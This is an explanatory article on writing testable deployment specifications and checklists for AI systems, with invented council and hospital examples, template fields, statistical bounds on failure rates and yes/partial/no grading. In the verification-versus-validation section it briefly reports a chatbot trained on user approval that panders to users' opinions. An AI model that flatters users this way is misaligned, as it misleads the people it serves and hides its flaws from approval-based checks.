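# Specification templates and checklists for deciding whether an AI system is ready to deploy

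## What are specification templates and deployment checklists?

A deployment checklist is a list of questions that an organisation answers before it puts an AI system into real use. Each question is about a condition that must be true of the system or of the organisation running it, such as that the assistant gives correct answers, or that a named person can switch it off at any hour. A specification is a document that states each condition exactly, with the test, the threshold and the evidence that would show it holds. A specification template is a blank version of that document, with fixed fields so that every writer describes every condition in the same way. The fields also make a missing threshold easier to spot than it would be in several pages of prose.

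Deployment includes a developer's own use of a system as well as its public launch, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments on AI safety. They add that outsiders know especially little about systems in internal use. Specification templates and deployment checklists therefore apply to a town hall's chatbot and to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), whether the system is used internally or released to the public.

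### From a written condition to a decision

In an invented example, a city council wants an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. The staff worry that wrong answers will cost people money, so they set the condition that the assistant's answers agree with the council's published rules. To make this testable, they specify 400 questions drawn from past enquiries, two benefits officers to mark the answers, a target of 95 percent correct and a minimum of 90 percent. They also write down the operating conditions, meaning the users, tasks, languages, tools and settings for which an approval would hold. Here, the approval would cover residents typing in English on the council's website.

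The condition becomes a checklist item: "Does the assistant answer housing-benefit questions correctly, as specified?" An assessor answers yes, partial or no, and must base the answer on evidence, such as a test result, document, log or interview. Suppose the officers mark 372 of the 400 answers correct. That is 93 percent, which is above the minimum but below the target, so the answer is partial. The council then writes a corrective action plan that states what must be done to reach a yes, who will do it and by when. Some items are gates, which need a yes regardless of the other answers. One gate might be whether the assistant hands the conversation to a member of staff when a resident reports an emergency. Someone independent of the project checks the answers, and then an official with the authority to refuse deployment makes the decision.

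Official guidance takes a similar approach. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), written for a network of software testers across UK government departments, has teams set performance targets at the planning stage, test against them before release and summarise the results in a scorecard. In the sample scorecard, which uses illustrative figures, the system has met its 90 percent accuracy target and responds in 800 milliseconds on average against a limit of one second, but testers have found two security vulnerabilities. The test report ends with a recommendation to proceed, to proceed on conditions, or to go back and rework something. Teams then complete a deployment checklist, which covers items such as whether they have set up monitoring alerts, and record who approved the launch.

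Part of a specification can be a program. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a way of working with language models in which developers write requirements as test sets with known good answers, scoring rubrics and thresholds, and rerun them for as long as the system is in service. The council's 400 questions would work as such a test set.

AI companies also use the word "specification" in another sense, which causes some confusion. OpenAI's "Model Spec" and Anthropic's "constitution" describe how each company wants its models to behave in general. A deployment specification is narrower and states what would count as proof that one system is ready for one use.

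### Three distinctions

A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models together with everything else people need to use them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A filter that blocks harmful text is part of the system, so testing the model alone reveals nothing about the filter. The council could pick an excellent model, connect it to last year's benefit rules and give residents wrong answers. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from the UK government's digital office, reserves "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model, and says teams need both. Few other writers keep to that vocabulary, but the wording matters less than making clear whether each condition applies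 to the model or the system.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is right for the use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for safety research, frames validation as the question "did I build the right system?" The next edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives an example of a system that passes verification but fails validation. Developers who train a chatbot to say things that users approve of can end up with one that panders to each user's opinions. The chatbot does well on user approval, but approval was the wrong target, and further testing against it would not reveal that.

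Usage varies here too. Boban defines validation as confirming that the system itself, rather than its specification, is fit for its intended use in real-world conditions. In practice, both definitions often lead to watching real users try the system. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" differently, to mean the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about an AI system. That is closer to independent verification, in which people who neither built the system nor gain from its approval check the answers and the evidence.

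The remaining distinction is between behaviour and process. ITU's *AI4H requirement specifications* (2023), a template for health AI from the United Nations telecommunications agency, has room for both. One sample entry is a sensitivity of 97 percent, which means that the system detects 97 of every 100 people who have the disease. Other entries concern a procedure for managing changes to the software, or a process for auditing its quality. A test can settle the first kind of condition. For the second kind an assessor has to read documents and talk to people. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, a specimen from a Singaporean testing toolkit, keeps the two apart on its summary page: three technical tests out of three "successfully run", and 32 of 85 process checks marked "Yes". (A test that has run successfully has finished. Whether the system did well on it is another matter.)

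Singapore AISI argues that the process conditions matter as well as the tests. When a company discovers that its system behaves in a worrying way, much of the resulting risk depends on whether staff escalate the problem or play it down in favour of other priorities, and a test of the system will not predict which they will do. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) likewise separate what an organisation must have in place, such as trained staff and a stated tolerance for risk, from what its developers must do for each AI system. They argue that ethical principles do not bring about responsible use by themselves, so organisations have to translate them into workable processes.

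A weakness of process conditions is that an organisation can often satisfy them by producing a document. Entries in the ITU template typically require the developer to specify, define or list some property, but leave the value open. The 97 percent is only an example, and a developer who wrote 60 percent would have filled in the template just as completely. A finished template therefore shows that someone has stated a threshold. Judging whether the threshold is any good is a separate task, which belongs to validation.

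### Why AI is harder to specify than ordinary software

With ordinary software, the specification and the program resemble each other. Boban's example is a rule that grants eligibility to people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. A tester tries an applicant who meets both limits, one who fails only one, one who fails both, and one who earns exactly £20,000. After that, the tester can be nearly certain that the rule works.

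A language model given the same question twice may produce two different answers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, part of the *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), therefore requires agencies to define how they will decide that a test has passed. According to the guidance, a single run may not be enough, and testers may have to repeat a test many times and set a threshold for the results. If an assistant gets a certain question wrong once in every 100 attempts, a single attempt will be correct 99 percent of the time, and 50 attempts will all be correct about 60 percent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). A condition such as "never gives a wrong figure" has to be restated as an acceptable error rate, which someone has to choose.

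Current AI models also learn their behaviour from data, so there is no hand-written rule to compare with the specification. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as "a learned specification derived from data", which means a system can misbehave even if every line of its code is correct. Requirements must therefore cover the data too. When nobody can state the correct output in advance, the Australian guidance suggests comparing the system with whatever did the job before, including people working by hand. Another suggestion is metamorphic testing, where the tester changes the input and checks that the output responds as it should. For example, if a resident rewords a question about housing benefit, the amount in the answer should stay the same.

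Then there is the range of inputs. Bengio and colleagues call a setting open-ended when it presents so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, go as far as calling complete specification in advance unrealistic for systems that learn. They work with a standard formula from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for:

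D, S ⊨ R

R stands for the requirements, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, what the machine must do. D is the set of assumptions about the machine's surroundings. The symbol ⊨ means that R follows from S and D, so if the assumptions hold and the machine does what S prescribes, people get what they wanted. For an automatic braking system, R might be that the car does not hit pedestrians, S that it detects them and brakes in time, and D that they are visible.

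Bennaceur and colleagues built such a system in a driving simulator, with a learned detector feeding a braking controller that follows fixed rules. They then varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. They treated failures in extreme fog differently, as evidence that the system's intended operating conditions had not been specified clearly enough, so those assumptions needed fixing before anyone blamed the detector. They do not claim to have found every failure, since the search covers only the features someone thought to vary. This is a simplified demonstration on one system, but it seems to be true in general that a positive result holds only for the conditions D under which it was obtained, which is why a specification needs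 to list its operating conditions.

It is unclear how well existing methods work for all this. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* cites a review of the field that found conventional ways of writing and checking requirements transfer poorly to machine learning. The review also found that researchers have only weakly evaluated the proposed replacements.

### Where the practice comes from

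The specification descends from the requirements document used in software engineering. Two standards, IEEE 830 (1998) and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (2018), describe what such a document should contain, and ITU lists both among the references for its health template. Engineers working in this tradition number each requirement and use "SHALL" for what is mandatory, "SHOULD" for what is recommended and "MAY" for what is optional. The tradition also introduced traceability, which means that each requirement can be linked to the test that checks it. ITU intends its tables to serve first as checklists and later, in the testing phase, as the source of test cases.

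The checklist draws more on aviation and surgery. In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight because the crew had left its control surfaces locked, and US Army pilots responded with short lists to go through before take-off. The World Health Organization's 2008 surgical checklist, which hospitals have since tested in trials, has the operating team stop at set points, including just before the first incision, to confirm a few essentials aloud. Both contributed brevity and a fixed moment at which work pauses until someone has given the answers. Documentation sheets came last, in 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and what uses it suits, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits. These contributed disclosure in a standard format. However, a model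 card has no pass mark, so a developer can publish an honest one for a system that nobody should use.

### Reminder, report and gate

The same list can serve as a reminder to the people building a system, a report to outsiders, or a test that can stop a deployment. CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025), a set of detailed yes/no questions from a coalition of health organisations, serves the first two purposes. It is meant to guide development and help teams review their own work, and it gives them a format for reporting to independent reviewers. The European Union's 2020 assessment list was also a self-assessment tool.

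The same wording can work as a reminder but fail as a report or a test. The question "Have you considered whether the system treats some groups worse than others?" may prompt a team to look, but a reader cannot learn from a yes what the team found. A team can also truthfully answer yes after only discussing the subject, and then deploy the system. To block a deployment, the item needs a measurement and a limit that the organisation set before it saw the results. For example, it could require that error rates for any two groups differ by no more than three percentage points on a stated set of cases.

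Someone must also have the authority to stop a deployment. Boban insists that the UK framework "is not a checklist or a rigid standard" and encourages departments to adapt it, yet also expects governance boards to make go/no-go decisions on the evidence it produces. These aims are compatible but in tension, because a department that can adapt the questions can also remove one it would fail. Frontier developers sometimes present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case leaves more room for judgement than a list of answers, and its reader must be just as willing to refuse. A careless yes wastes only a little time when a checklist serves as a reminder, but when it decides whether a product ships, the people answering have a reason to count a partly met item as a yes. The wording of each item and the independence of whoever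 checks it then matter much more.

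## How is a condition written so that it can be tested?

Most conditions start as principles that people agree with but can't check, such as "the system is safe". Before such a principle can become a checklist item, someone has to decide what could go wrong and how much of it they will accept.

### From a principle to six conditions

Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. A nurse reads every draft, corrects it where necessary and approves it before it goes out. (The hospital and its test results are invented.)

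The board wants the assistant to be safe, so the staff start by asking how it could harm someone. A patient with chest pain might get a friendly offer of an appointment next week. A reply might state the wrong dose of a medicine. The assistant might be worse in Polish than in English. After a mistake, the hospital might be unable to tell what the assistant had drafted and what the nurse had changed. Messages might pile up during an outage, and a patient who thinks a nurse composed the reply might trust it too much. The staff turn each worry into a condition:

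- **C1:** The assistant misses fewer than 1 percent of emergencies.
- **C2:** Fewer than 1 percent of drafts that state a dose state a wrong one.
- **C3:** The hospital has tested the assistant in all six languages it serves.
- **C4:** The hospital logs every draft and every approval.
- **C5:** Staff have written and rehearsed a fallback procedure for when the assistant is unavailable.
- **C6:** The hospital tells patients that software drafts the replies.

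The list leaves out privacy and security, which a real hospital would need to cover. It is also still too vague to test. For C1, the staff first have to define an emergency. They define it as a message that would lead two doctors, reading it separately, to both send the patient to hospital the same day. A miss is then a draft that does not tell such a patient to seek urgent help.

They also have to decide whether to count misses in the drafts or in the replies that are sent, since an attentive nurse would catch some. They choose the drafts, which is stricter and doesn't depend on the nurse's attention. One bias that the Digital Transformation Agency wants Australian agencies to look for is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system and ignore contradictory information. The drawback is that testing the drafts doesn't measure how many misses the nurses would catch.

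The denominator is easy to get wrong. C1 concerns the share of emergencies that the assistant misses, not the share of all messages. If 2 percent of messages describe an emergency, a random sample of 400 contains only about eight emergencies, and getting all eight right proves very little. So the hospital collects 400 past emergency messages. For C2, it needs 400 drafts that state a dose.

The other conditions also need to be made testable, though most don't need statistics. For C4, the staff can run the assistant for a trial week and check that the number of replies the messaging system sent exactly matches the number of log entries that show both a draft and a named approver. C5 needs a written procedure and a dated record of a shift in which staff switched off the assistant and followed the procedure. C6 needs a notice, in the patient's language, next to the box where patients type. C3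 needs markers who can read the test messages and a minimum number of messages per language, because otherwise a single message in each language would meet the condition.

### The fields of a template

A template makes the writer take these decisions for every condition. Filled in for C1, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for C1 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C1, revision 1 |
| Statement | The assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies |
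| Operating conditions | Adult patients writing through the hospital's website, in the languages listed under C3; a nurse approves each reply |
| Measure | Emergency messages whose draft does not advise urgent help, divided by all emergency messages |
| Threshold | Below 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Test method and sample size | 400 past emergencies, one draft each, marked by two doctors |
| Required evidence | The messages, drafts and marks, with dates |
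| Owner | Head of patient messaging |
| Verifier | A safety officer from outside the project |
| System version | Model version, written instructions to the model, medicines database, filter settings |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or any change to the version |

An identifier lets people link a condition to its test, and a condition without one is easily lost. Even official templates have missing or repeated identifiers. In ITU's template for health AI, three rows of the table on system design lack an identifier, including the row that requires developers to define how they remove bias from their data. The summary of the Australian standard lists criterion 144, on announcing a system's retirement, twice and omits criterion 145, which in the full text is the duty to keep compliance records. An agency that built its checklist from the summary would leave that duty out.

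The statement should make a single claim. A reviewer can't honestly answer yes or no to "Replies are accurate and logged" when only half of it is true. The statement should also specify the operating conditions. Otherwise, someone will eventually use a result from adult outpatients to justify using the assistant on the children's ward.

Unless a condition states its measure, each reader picks a different one. But a single measure can mislead. An assistant that sent every patient to the emergency department would miss no emergencies and so pass C1. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that relying on a single metric can create false confidence and advises agencies to select several that complement each other. A fuller specification would therefore pair C1 with a limit on false alarms.

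Without a threshold, people argue after the test about whether the result is good enough. The right threshold depends on how much harm people will accept in return for the benefits, so it can't be calculated. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, compares the choice to setting a speed limit, which implicitly allows some accidents in exchange for mobility. Converting the percentage into a number of people helps. If the hospital receives 2,000 emergency messages a year, a 1 percent limit allows up to 20 drafts that overlook an emergency, counted before the nurse checks them.

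If the test method and sample size are left blank, a team can satisfy the condition with 20 easy messages. The evidence field should require the drafts and marks themselves, because a verifier cannot redo the count from a summary alone. An unmet condition tends to stay unmet if it has no owner. Without a verifier, whoever wants the system approved can simply claim that the condition has been met.

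The version field matters more for AI than for most software. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, the testing stage of its standard, small changes to ordinary software may have limited consequences, but a step change in test data or parameters can be significant for an AI system. The agency uses "formal testing" only for tests of a fixed version whose results decide whether to deploy. For the hospital, the version includes everything that shapes a draft, so rewording the instructions to the model creates a new version even though the model is the same. In *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, a protocol for statistical offices that use AI to develop methods, Tam (2026) goes further and wants a record of the prompts, the data and the versions of all software libraries. Tam reasons that a later run with a different library is not the same test.

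An expiry date prevents an approval from remaining in force after its evidence is out of date. The expiry terms should also cover unannounced changes. A supplier may update a model automatically, and a system that learns while in use can change its behaviour under the same version number. The Australian guidance covers both cases and suggests finding out whether such updates can be switched off.

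### Two published templates

ITU's template has fifteen sections of requirements, each with its own table. The first sections cover the intended use, the system's functions, its users and its operating environment. Next come design constraints and interfaces, then a long section on performance, safety, security and quality, and another on the design of the data and the model. The remaining sections cover deployment, user documentation, assumptions, quality processes, risk management, change management and validation. Each table row has an identifier, a requirement and a description, which often includes examples but is sometimes blank. For example, R-PER9 identifies the ninth performance requirement.

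Some of these sections would be useful to the hospital. In the section on users, developers specify each group's education, experience, technical skills and need for training, which would make the hospital think about who the approving nurses are. In the section on data, they state where the data came from, how people labelled it, and how they kept training data separate from test data. The "Operating environment" section mostly covers computing, including hardware, operating systems, backups and the site's energy rating. A developer could complete it without stating which patients the system is for, because ITU puts that information elsewhere.

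A traceability matrix follows the requirements. It is a table that links questions about a health application to the items that would answer them. The remaining columns are for the "verification status" of each item in each field of medicine, such as ophthalmology. One row is for a confidence interval around the model's accuracy, and another is for the conditions under which developers did not test it. Compared with the eleven fields above, ITU's matrix is strong on identifiers and coverage but has no columns for a threshold, a sample size, an owner or an expiry date. ITU describes the template as generic and expects teams to adapt it, so a hospital could add those columns.

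The Australian standard has 42 statements, broken into 148 numbered criteria. Some statements apply throughout a system's life, and the others apply to particular stages, from design to decommissioning. Each statement sets out what an agency has to achieve, and each criterion under it is either required or recommended. Notes suggest ways to meet the criteria and are optional unless otherwise specified.

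The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*, "Test for specified behaviour", has six required criteria. Agencies must have people check the design of the tests, measure performance against metrics they defined earlier, confirm that humans can oversee and control the system, and test its explanations, calibration and logging. The notes on logging are concrete enough for testers to answer yes or no. Testers verify that the system records warnings and errors, and that it records who made each relevant change, when, and in which version. The criterion on checking test design, however, has no notes.

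Most of the hospital's conditions have a counterpart in the standard. Criterion 24, which is close to C6, requires agencies to indicate when a user is interacting with an AI system. Criterion 113 requires plans for keeping critical systems running during disruptions, but testing those plans appears only in the optional notes. An agency could meet the criterion with an untested plan, so C5 is stricter. The standard also gives little guidance on statistics. The advice to determine the statistical significance of test results is in the notes to criterion 94, which is only recommended. As with ITU's template, whoever uses the standard has to supply the numbers.

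### Controls and tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) offers a grid that makes it easy to see which kinds of check are missing, which neither template does. The paper groups the European Union AI law's duties for high-risk systems under eleven requirements, splits those into 48 smaller ones and attaches 66 verification activities. It then classifies each activity by type and target. The type is either a control, which checks processes, or a test, which checks behaviour. The target can be one or more of the data, the model, the processes around them and the final product. The table below gives an example from the paper for each combination of type and target and shows where the hospital's six conditions would fall.

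| Target | Example of a control | Example of a test | Hospital's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset versions are on record | Look for groups that the data under-represents | None |
| Model | Standard documentation is available | Compare stated confidence with actual performance | None |
| Processes | Each task has a responsible person | Cause faults deliberately and watch the recovery | C4, C5 |
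| Final product | Users know they are dealing with AI | Measure performance for the intended purpose | C1, C2, C3, C6 |

The first two rows show that none of the hospital's conditions directly concerns the data or the model. That may be reasonable for a hospital that buys its model from a supplier and cannot see the training data, but the hospital should make that choice deliberately. The grid also helps with conditions that could go in either column. Buscemi and colleagues classify logging as a control, whereas the Australian standard requires testing it. For C4, the hospital should probably do both by reading the logging policy and then comparing the counts.

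Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. This partly reflects the law, much of which concerns documentation and management. An organisation could therefore complete most of the list without running the system.

Buscemi and colleagues apply the grid to a system at the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania that uses AI to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries report what engineers did, such as testing the system with synthetic attacks. Others are still instructions, such as to "provide detection rate" and response time under heavy traffic, with no pass mark for either. The grid is a good way to find missing conditions, but each one still needs a measure, a threshold and a sample size.

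### How much testing a yes needs

In the hospital's two main tests, the assistant misses none of the 400 emergencies (C1), and two of the 400 drafts contain a dosage error (C2). Both observed rates, 0 and 0.5 percent, are below 1 percent, but this does not establish that either condition is met, because the hospital cares about the rate across all future messages and has seen only a sample.

Suppose an assistant misses 1 percent of emergencies. It has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of handling 100 emergencies without a miss. A hospital that tested 100 emergencies and saw no misses could easily have an assistant that fails the condition.

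To rule that out, the hospital can ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean run of n trials became implausible. The usual convention is to draw the line at 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were that high or higher, a clean run would happen at most 5 percent of the time. For a bound below 1 percent, n must be at least 299, since 298 clean trials give 1.0002 percent and 299 give 0.997 percent. C1's 400 clean trials give a bound of 0.75 percent, which is enough for a yes. The rule of three approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, and 3/400 is also 0.75 percent.

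The 95 percent confidence level is also a choice. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 230 clean trials at 90 percent confidence and 459 at 99 percent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying systems that learn by trial and error, uses the same formula with a looser target, a failure rate of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence, which takes about 45 clean trials.

When there are failures, the reasoning is the same but the sum is longer. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer falls to 5 percent, a method known as Clopper–Pearson. For C2's two errors in 400:

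(1 − p)^400 + 400p(1 − p)^399 + 79,800p²(1 − p)^398 = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of no errors, one error and two errors. The solution is about 1.6 percent. The hospital has observed an error rate of 0.5 percent but cannot rule out one above 1 percent, so it has not shown that C2 holds, and the answer cannot be yes. (Whether it is partial or no depends on the minimum that the specification sets.)

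Each failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence:

| Failures observed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The hospital's plan for C2 was therefore stricter than the staff may have realized, because with 400 trials only a perfect score could earn a yes. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would get a perfect score only about 13 percent of the time. Small tests can fail good systems as well as pass bad ones. A system with a true error rate of 0.2 percent, five times better than required, would fail a test of 299 trials with no failures allowed about 45 percent of the time. With 628 trials and up to two failures allowed, the same system would pass about 87 percent of the time, and the protection against a bad system would be the same. *CORE-RL* also notes that the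 required number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

Stricter limits require many more trials. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to public test sets of harmful requests, which developers use to check that a model refuses them. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000, it has a 73 percent chance of giving none on a set of 313 requests. Even the largest set in the review, which has 2,100 requests, is too small to certify a rate that low. A result with no harmful answers is still worth reporting with the upper bound on the true rate, which is 0.57 percent for 520 requests and 0.14 percent for 2,100.

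Many people put error bars of ±1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) around the observed failure rate p̂, a shortcut justified by the central limit theorem (CLT) when samples are large. When there are no failures, p̂ and the error bars are both zero, which wrongly makes 20 clean trials look as conclusive as 20,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested intervals of this type on simulated results and found that they perform badly on small samples. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, both of which are easy to compute with standard software.

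### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent. If the hospital had taken 40 emergencies and reworded each one ten times, it would have 400 drafts, but the assistant would probably handle all ten versions of a message in much the same way. In the worst case, the test would provide only as much evidence as 40 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 7.2 percent instead of 0.75 percent.

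The trials must also resemble real use. The operating conditions define what the sample should represent, which is one reason to write them down first. If none of the 400 emergencies were in one of the hospital's six languages, the bound would not apply to patients who write in that language, so C3 is a separate condition. The number of trials per language also matters. If the 400 were split evenly, each language would have about 67, and 67 trials without a failure would bring the upper bound down only to 4.4 percent.

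When the mix of test cases differs from real use in a known way, testers can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight existing test cases so that each class counts in proportion to its frequency in use. Suppose another assistant misses 2 of 40 emergencies that involve self-harm and none of 360 others. Its overall miss rate is 0.5 percent, but if self-harm accounts for half of real emergencies, the re-weighted rate is 2.5 percent. That figure depends largely on the 40 self-harm cases, so it is quite uncertain, and the simple formula no longer gives the right bound.

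The calculation also assumes that the doctors marked the drafts correctly. If they overlooked half of the assistant's misses, the true bound for C1 would be about 1.5 percent, which is above the threshold. The 400 trials are evidence only about the version of the assistant that produced the drafts, so the bound may not hold if the assistant changes.

Finally, a low failure rate on past messages is weak evidence that the assistant will withstand deliberate attacks. An attacker, unlike a patient with chest pain, looks for the wording that the assistant handles worst. The hospital would need a separate condition for such attacks and a different kind of test.

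### Why the threshold comes first

The 5 percent risk of passing a bad system applies to one test with one rule. If the hospital can change the rule after it sees the results, the risk rises by an unknown amount. After finding two dosage errors in 400 drafts, for example, the hospital might be tempted to decide that 2 percent was always the sensible limit, or that one of the errors was too minor to count. Either decision might be defensible, but the hospital would be making it because it lets the system pass.

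The first item on Tam's checklist for statistical offices is to state the acceptance threshold before testing. The accompanying case study shows how hard that is to follow. Tam was testing a method for running surveys with smaller samples and had set a limit of 8 percent on the relative error of regional estimates. On real census data, the method could not reduce the sample size at all within that limit. Tam then realised that the 8 percent had no outside basis, found that the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses a cut-off of 25 percent for its own regional figures, and adopted that. Under the new limit, the same method on the same data could reduce the sample size by 90 percent.

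Tam reports the change openly, and a published standard is a better basis than a number nobody had checked. But the search for a standard began only after the method failed. If the method had passed at 8 percent, nobody would have had a reason to look. Checking the threshold against outside standards before the test would have avoided the problem.

Repeating a test until the system passes has the same effect as moving the threshold. An assistant that misses exactly 1 percent of emergencies has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 299 in a test. If the hospital allows itself five attempts, each with new messages, the chance that the assistant passes at least once rises to about 22 percent. Adding trials until the result meets the threshold is a similar mistake. If the hospital finds two errors in 400 drafts, it cannot test another 228, find no more errors and report two errors in 628,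 because it would not have stopped at 628 if it had found a third. The specification should therefore set the number of trials, the failures allowed and the rule for any retest along with the threshold, and be dated before the first test.

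## What do yes, partial and no mean, and do assessors agree on them?

The hospital couldn't answer yes to C2 after finding two dosage errors in 400 drafts. It needs a minimum for partial to choose between partial and no, but its template has no field for one.

Suppose the hospital had noticed this before the test and added a twelfth field setting the minimum for C2 at an upper bound below 2 percent. For a test of 400 drafts, the two limits fix the answers in advance: zero errors is a yes, one to three is a partial, and four or more is a no. C2 had two errors, so it is a partial.

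"Yes" means the evidence shows that the full condition is met as specified. "Partial" means the evidence shows that the stated minimum is met, but not the full condition. "No" covers everything else, including items with no evidence. People often use "partial" more loosely, for anything that seems unfinished but not hopeless. Without a written minimum, an assessor who wants the system approved can nearly always find something the team has done and call the item partial.

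### "Not applicable" and "unknown"

Two other answers are easy to confuse with partial. "Not applicable" means that the situation a condition covers doesn't arise. C3, for example, is not applicable in a hospital whose patients all write in one language. "Unknown" means that the assessor lacks the evidence to choose, perhaps because the trial week for the logs hasn't finished. Recording either answer as partial would wrongly imply that someone has shown the system meets the minimum.

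Designers of medical checklists have struggled with the answers "not applicable" and "cannot answer". Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question, and many people use a checklist called AMSTAR to judge the quality of these reviews. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017) removed both answers when they revised the checklist as *AMSTAR 2*. They considered every item relevant to a modern review, and they wanted a review that leaves something out to get a no instead of the benefit of the doubt. People who tried the new version commented that the change forced them to make a judgement.

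Evidence from a similar checklist supports removing "unknown" as an answer. In *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews*, Perry, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) had three raters assess the same 31 reviews with AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS, a checklist that offers "no information" as an answer. At least one rater chose "no information" in 159 of 734 comparisons, but all three chose it in only 10. Usually one rater thought the information was missing and the other two gave an answer.

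Removing the "not applicable" answer was less successful, because some reviews don't pool their results statistically. For those reviews, Perry and colleagues had to write "No MA" (no meta-analysis) for the three AMSTAR 2 items about pooling.

For a deployment checklist, it seems best to keep both "unknown" and "not applicable" but give no credit for either. An unknown then counts as a no until the evidence arrives. A "not applicable" removes the item from the list, so it should come with a written reason that the verifier accepts.

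### Four situations that people call partial

Even with a written minimum, an item can end up as partial for quite different reasons.

The evidence may be inconclusive. For the hospital's assistant, two dosage errors in 400 drafts are compatible with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, which would be acceptable, and with one of 1.5 percent, which would be too high.

The result may fall short of the target. The council's housing-benefit assistant got 93 percent of its 400 test questions right, against a target of 95 percent and a minimum of 90 percent. An assistant whose true accuracy was 95 percent would score that low only about one time in twenty, so the council has fairly good evidence that its assistant isn't accurate enough yet.

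Coverage may be incomplete. If the hospital has tested four of its six languages, it doesn't know how well the system works for patients who write in the other two, even if the average result for the four is excellent.

Finally, the organisation may have only partly implemented a measure. A fallback procedure that staff have written but never rehearsed may work well in an outage, or it may rely on a phone number that nobody answers.

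A decision-maker who sees only the word "partial" can't tell these situations apart. More testing could settle the hospital's uncertainty about C2, but it would probably only confirm that the council's assistant falls short. The assessor should record which kind of partial it is along with the answer. An item can also be partial in more than one way, as would happen if the hospital had tested four languages and the assistant had done poorly in one.

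### The hospital's answers

With minimums filled in for the other conditions, the hospital's checklist looks like this:

| Item | Minimum for a partial | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies | Upper bound below 2% | No misses in 400; upper bound 0.75% | Yes |
| C2: fewer than 1% of drafts that state a dose state a wrong one | Upper bound below 2% | Two errors in 400; upper bound 1.6% | Partial (inconclusive) |
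| C3: hospital has tested all six languages | Four languages, covering 90% of messages | Tests in four languages, covering 94% of messages | Partial (coverage) |
| C4: hospital logs every draft and approval | None; any gap is a no | 1,840 replies in the trial week, 1,840 complete log entries | Yes |
| C5: staff have written and rehearsed a fallback procedure | A written procedure that every shift can find | A written procedure, but no record of a rehearsal | Partial (half implemented) |
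| C6: hospital tells patients that software drafts the replies | A notice in English next to the message box | No notice on the website | No |

The hospital left the middle grade out of C4 because it couldn't think of a gap in the log that it would accept. Shea and colleagues likewise offer "partial yes" only on items where they thought partial adherence was worth identifying.

One answer can also limit what another covers. The yes for C1 is based on emergencies in the four languages the hospital has tested, so it doesn't cover patients who write in the other two. If a summary included the yes but left out the partial for C3, readers could wrongly assume that the yes applied to all six languages.

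C6 would still be a no if the hospital had agreed on the wording of a notice and planned to publish it next week, because patients can't see it yet. Plans like this belong in the corrective action plan.

### A published scheme with a middle grade

Frontier developers publish model reports that describe, among other things, tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria for what a report should include about these tests. They wrote the criteria with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a "minimum" that earns partial credit, and most also list further elements needed for full credit.

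For example, the criterion on statistical uncertainty requires a report, at a minimum, to give a suitable measure of uncertainty with its main results, such as a standard error or a confidence interval, and to state the confidence level of any interval. For full credit, the report must also state how many times the developer ran the test on each model, and give the uncertainty in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph.

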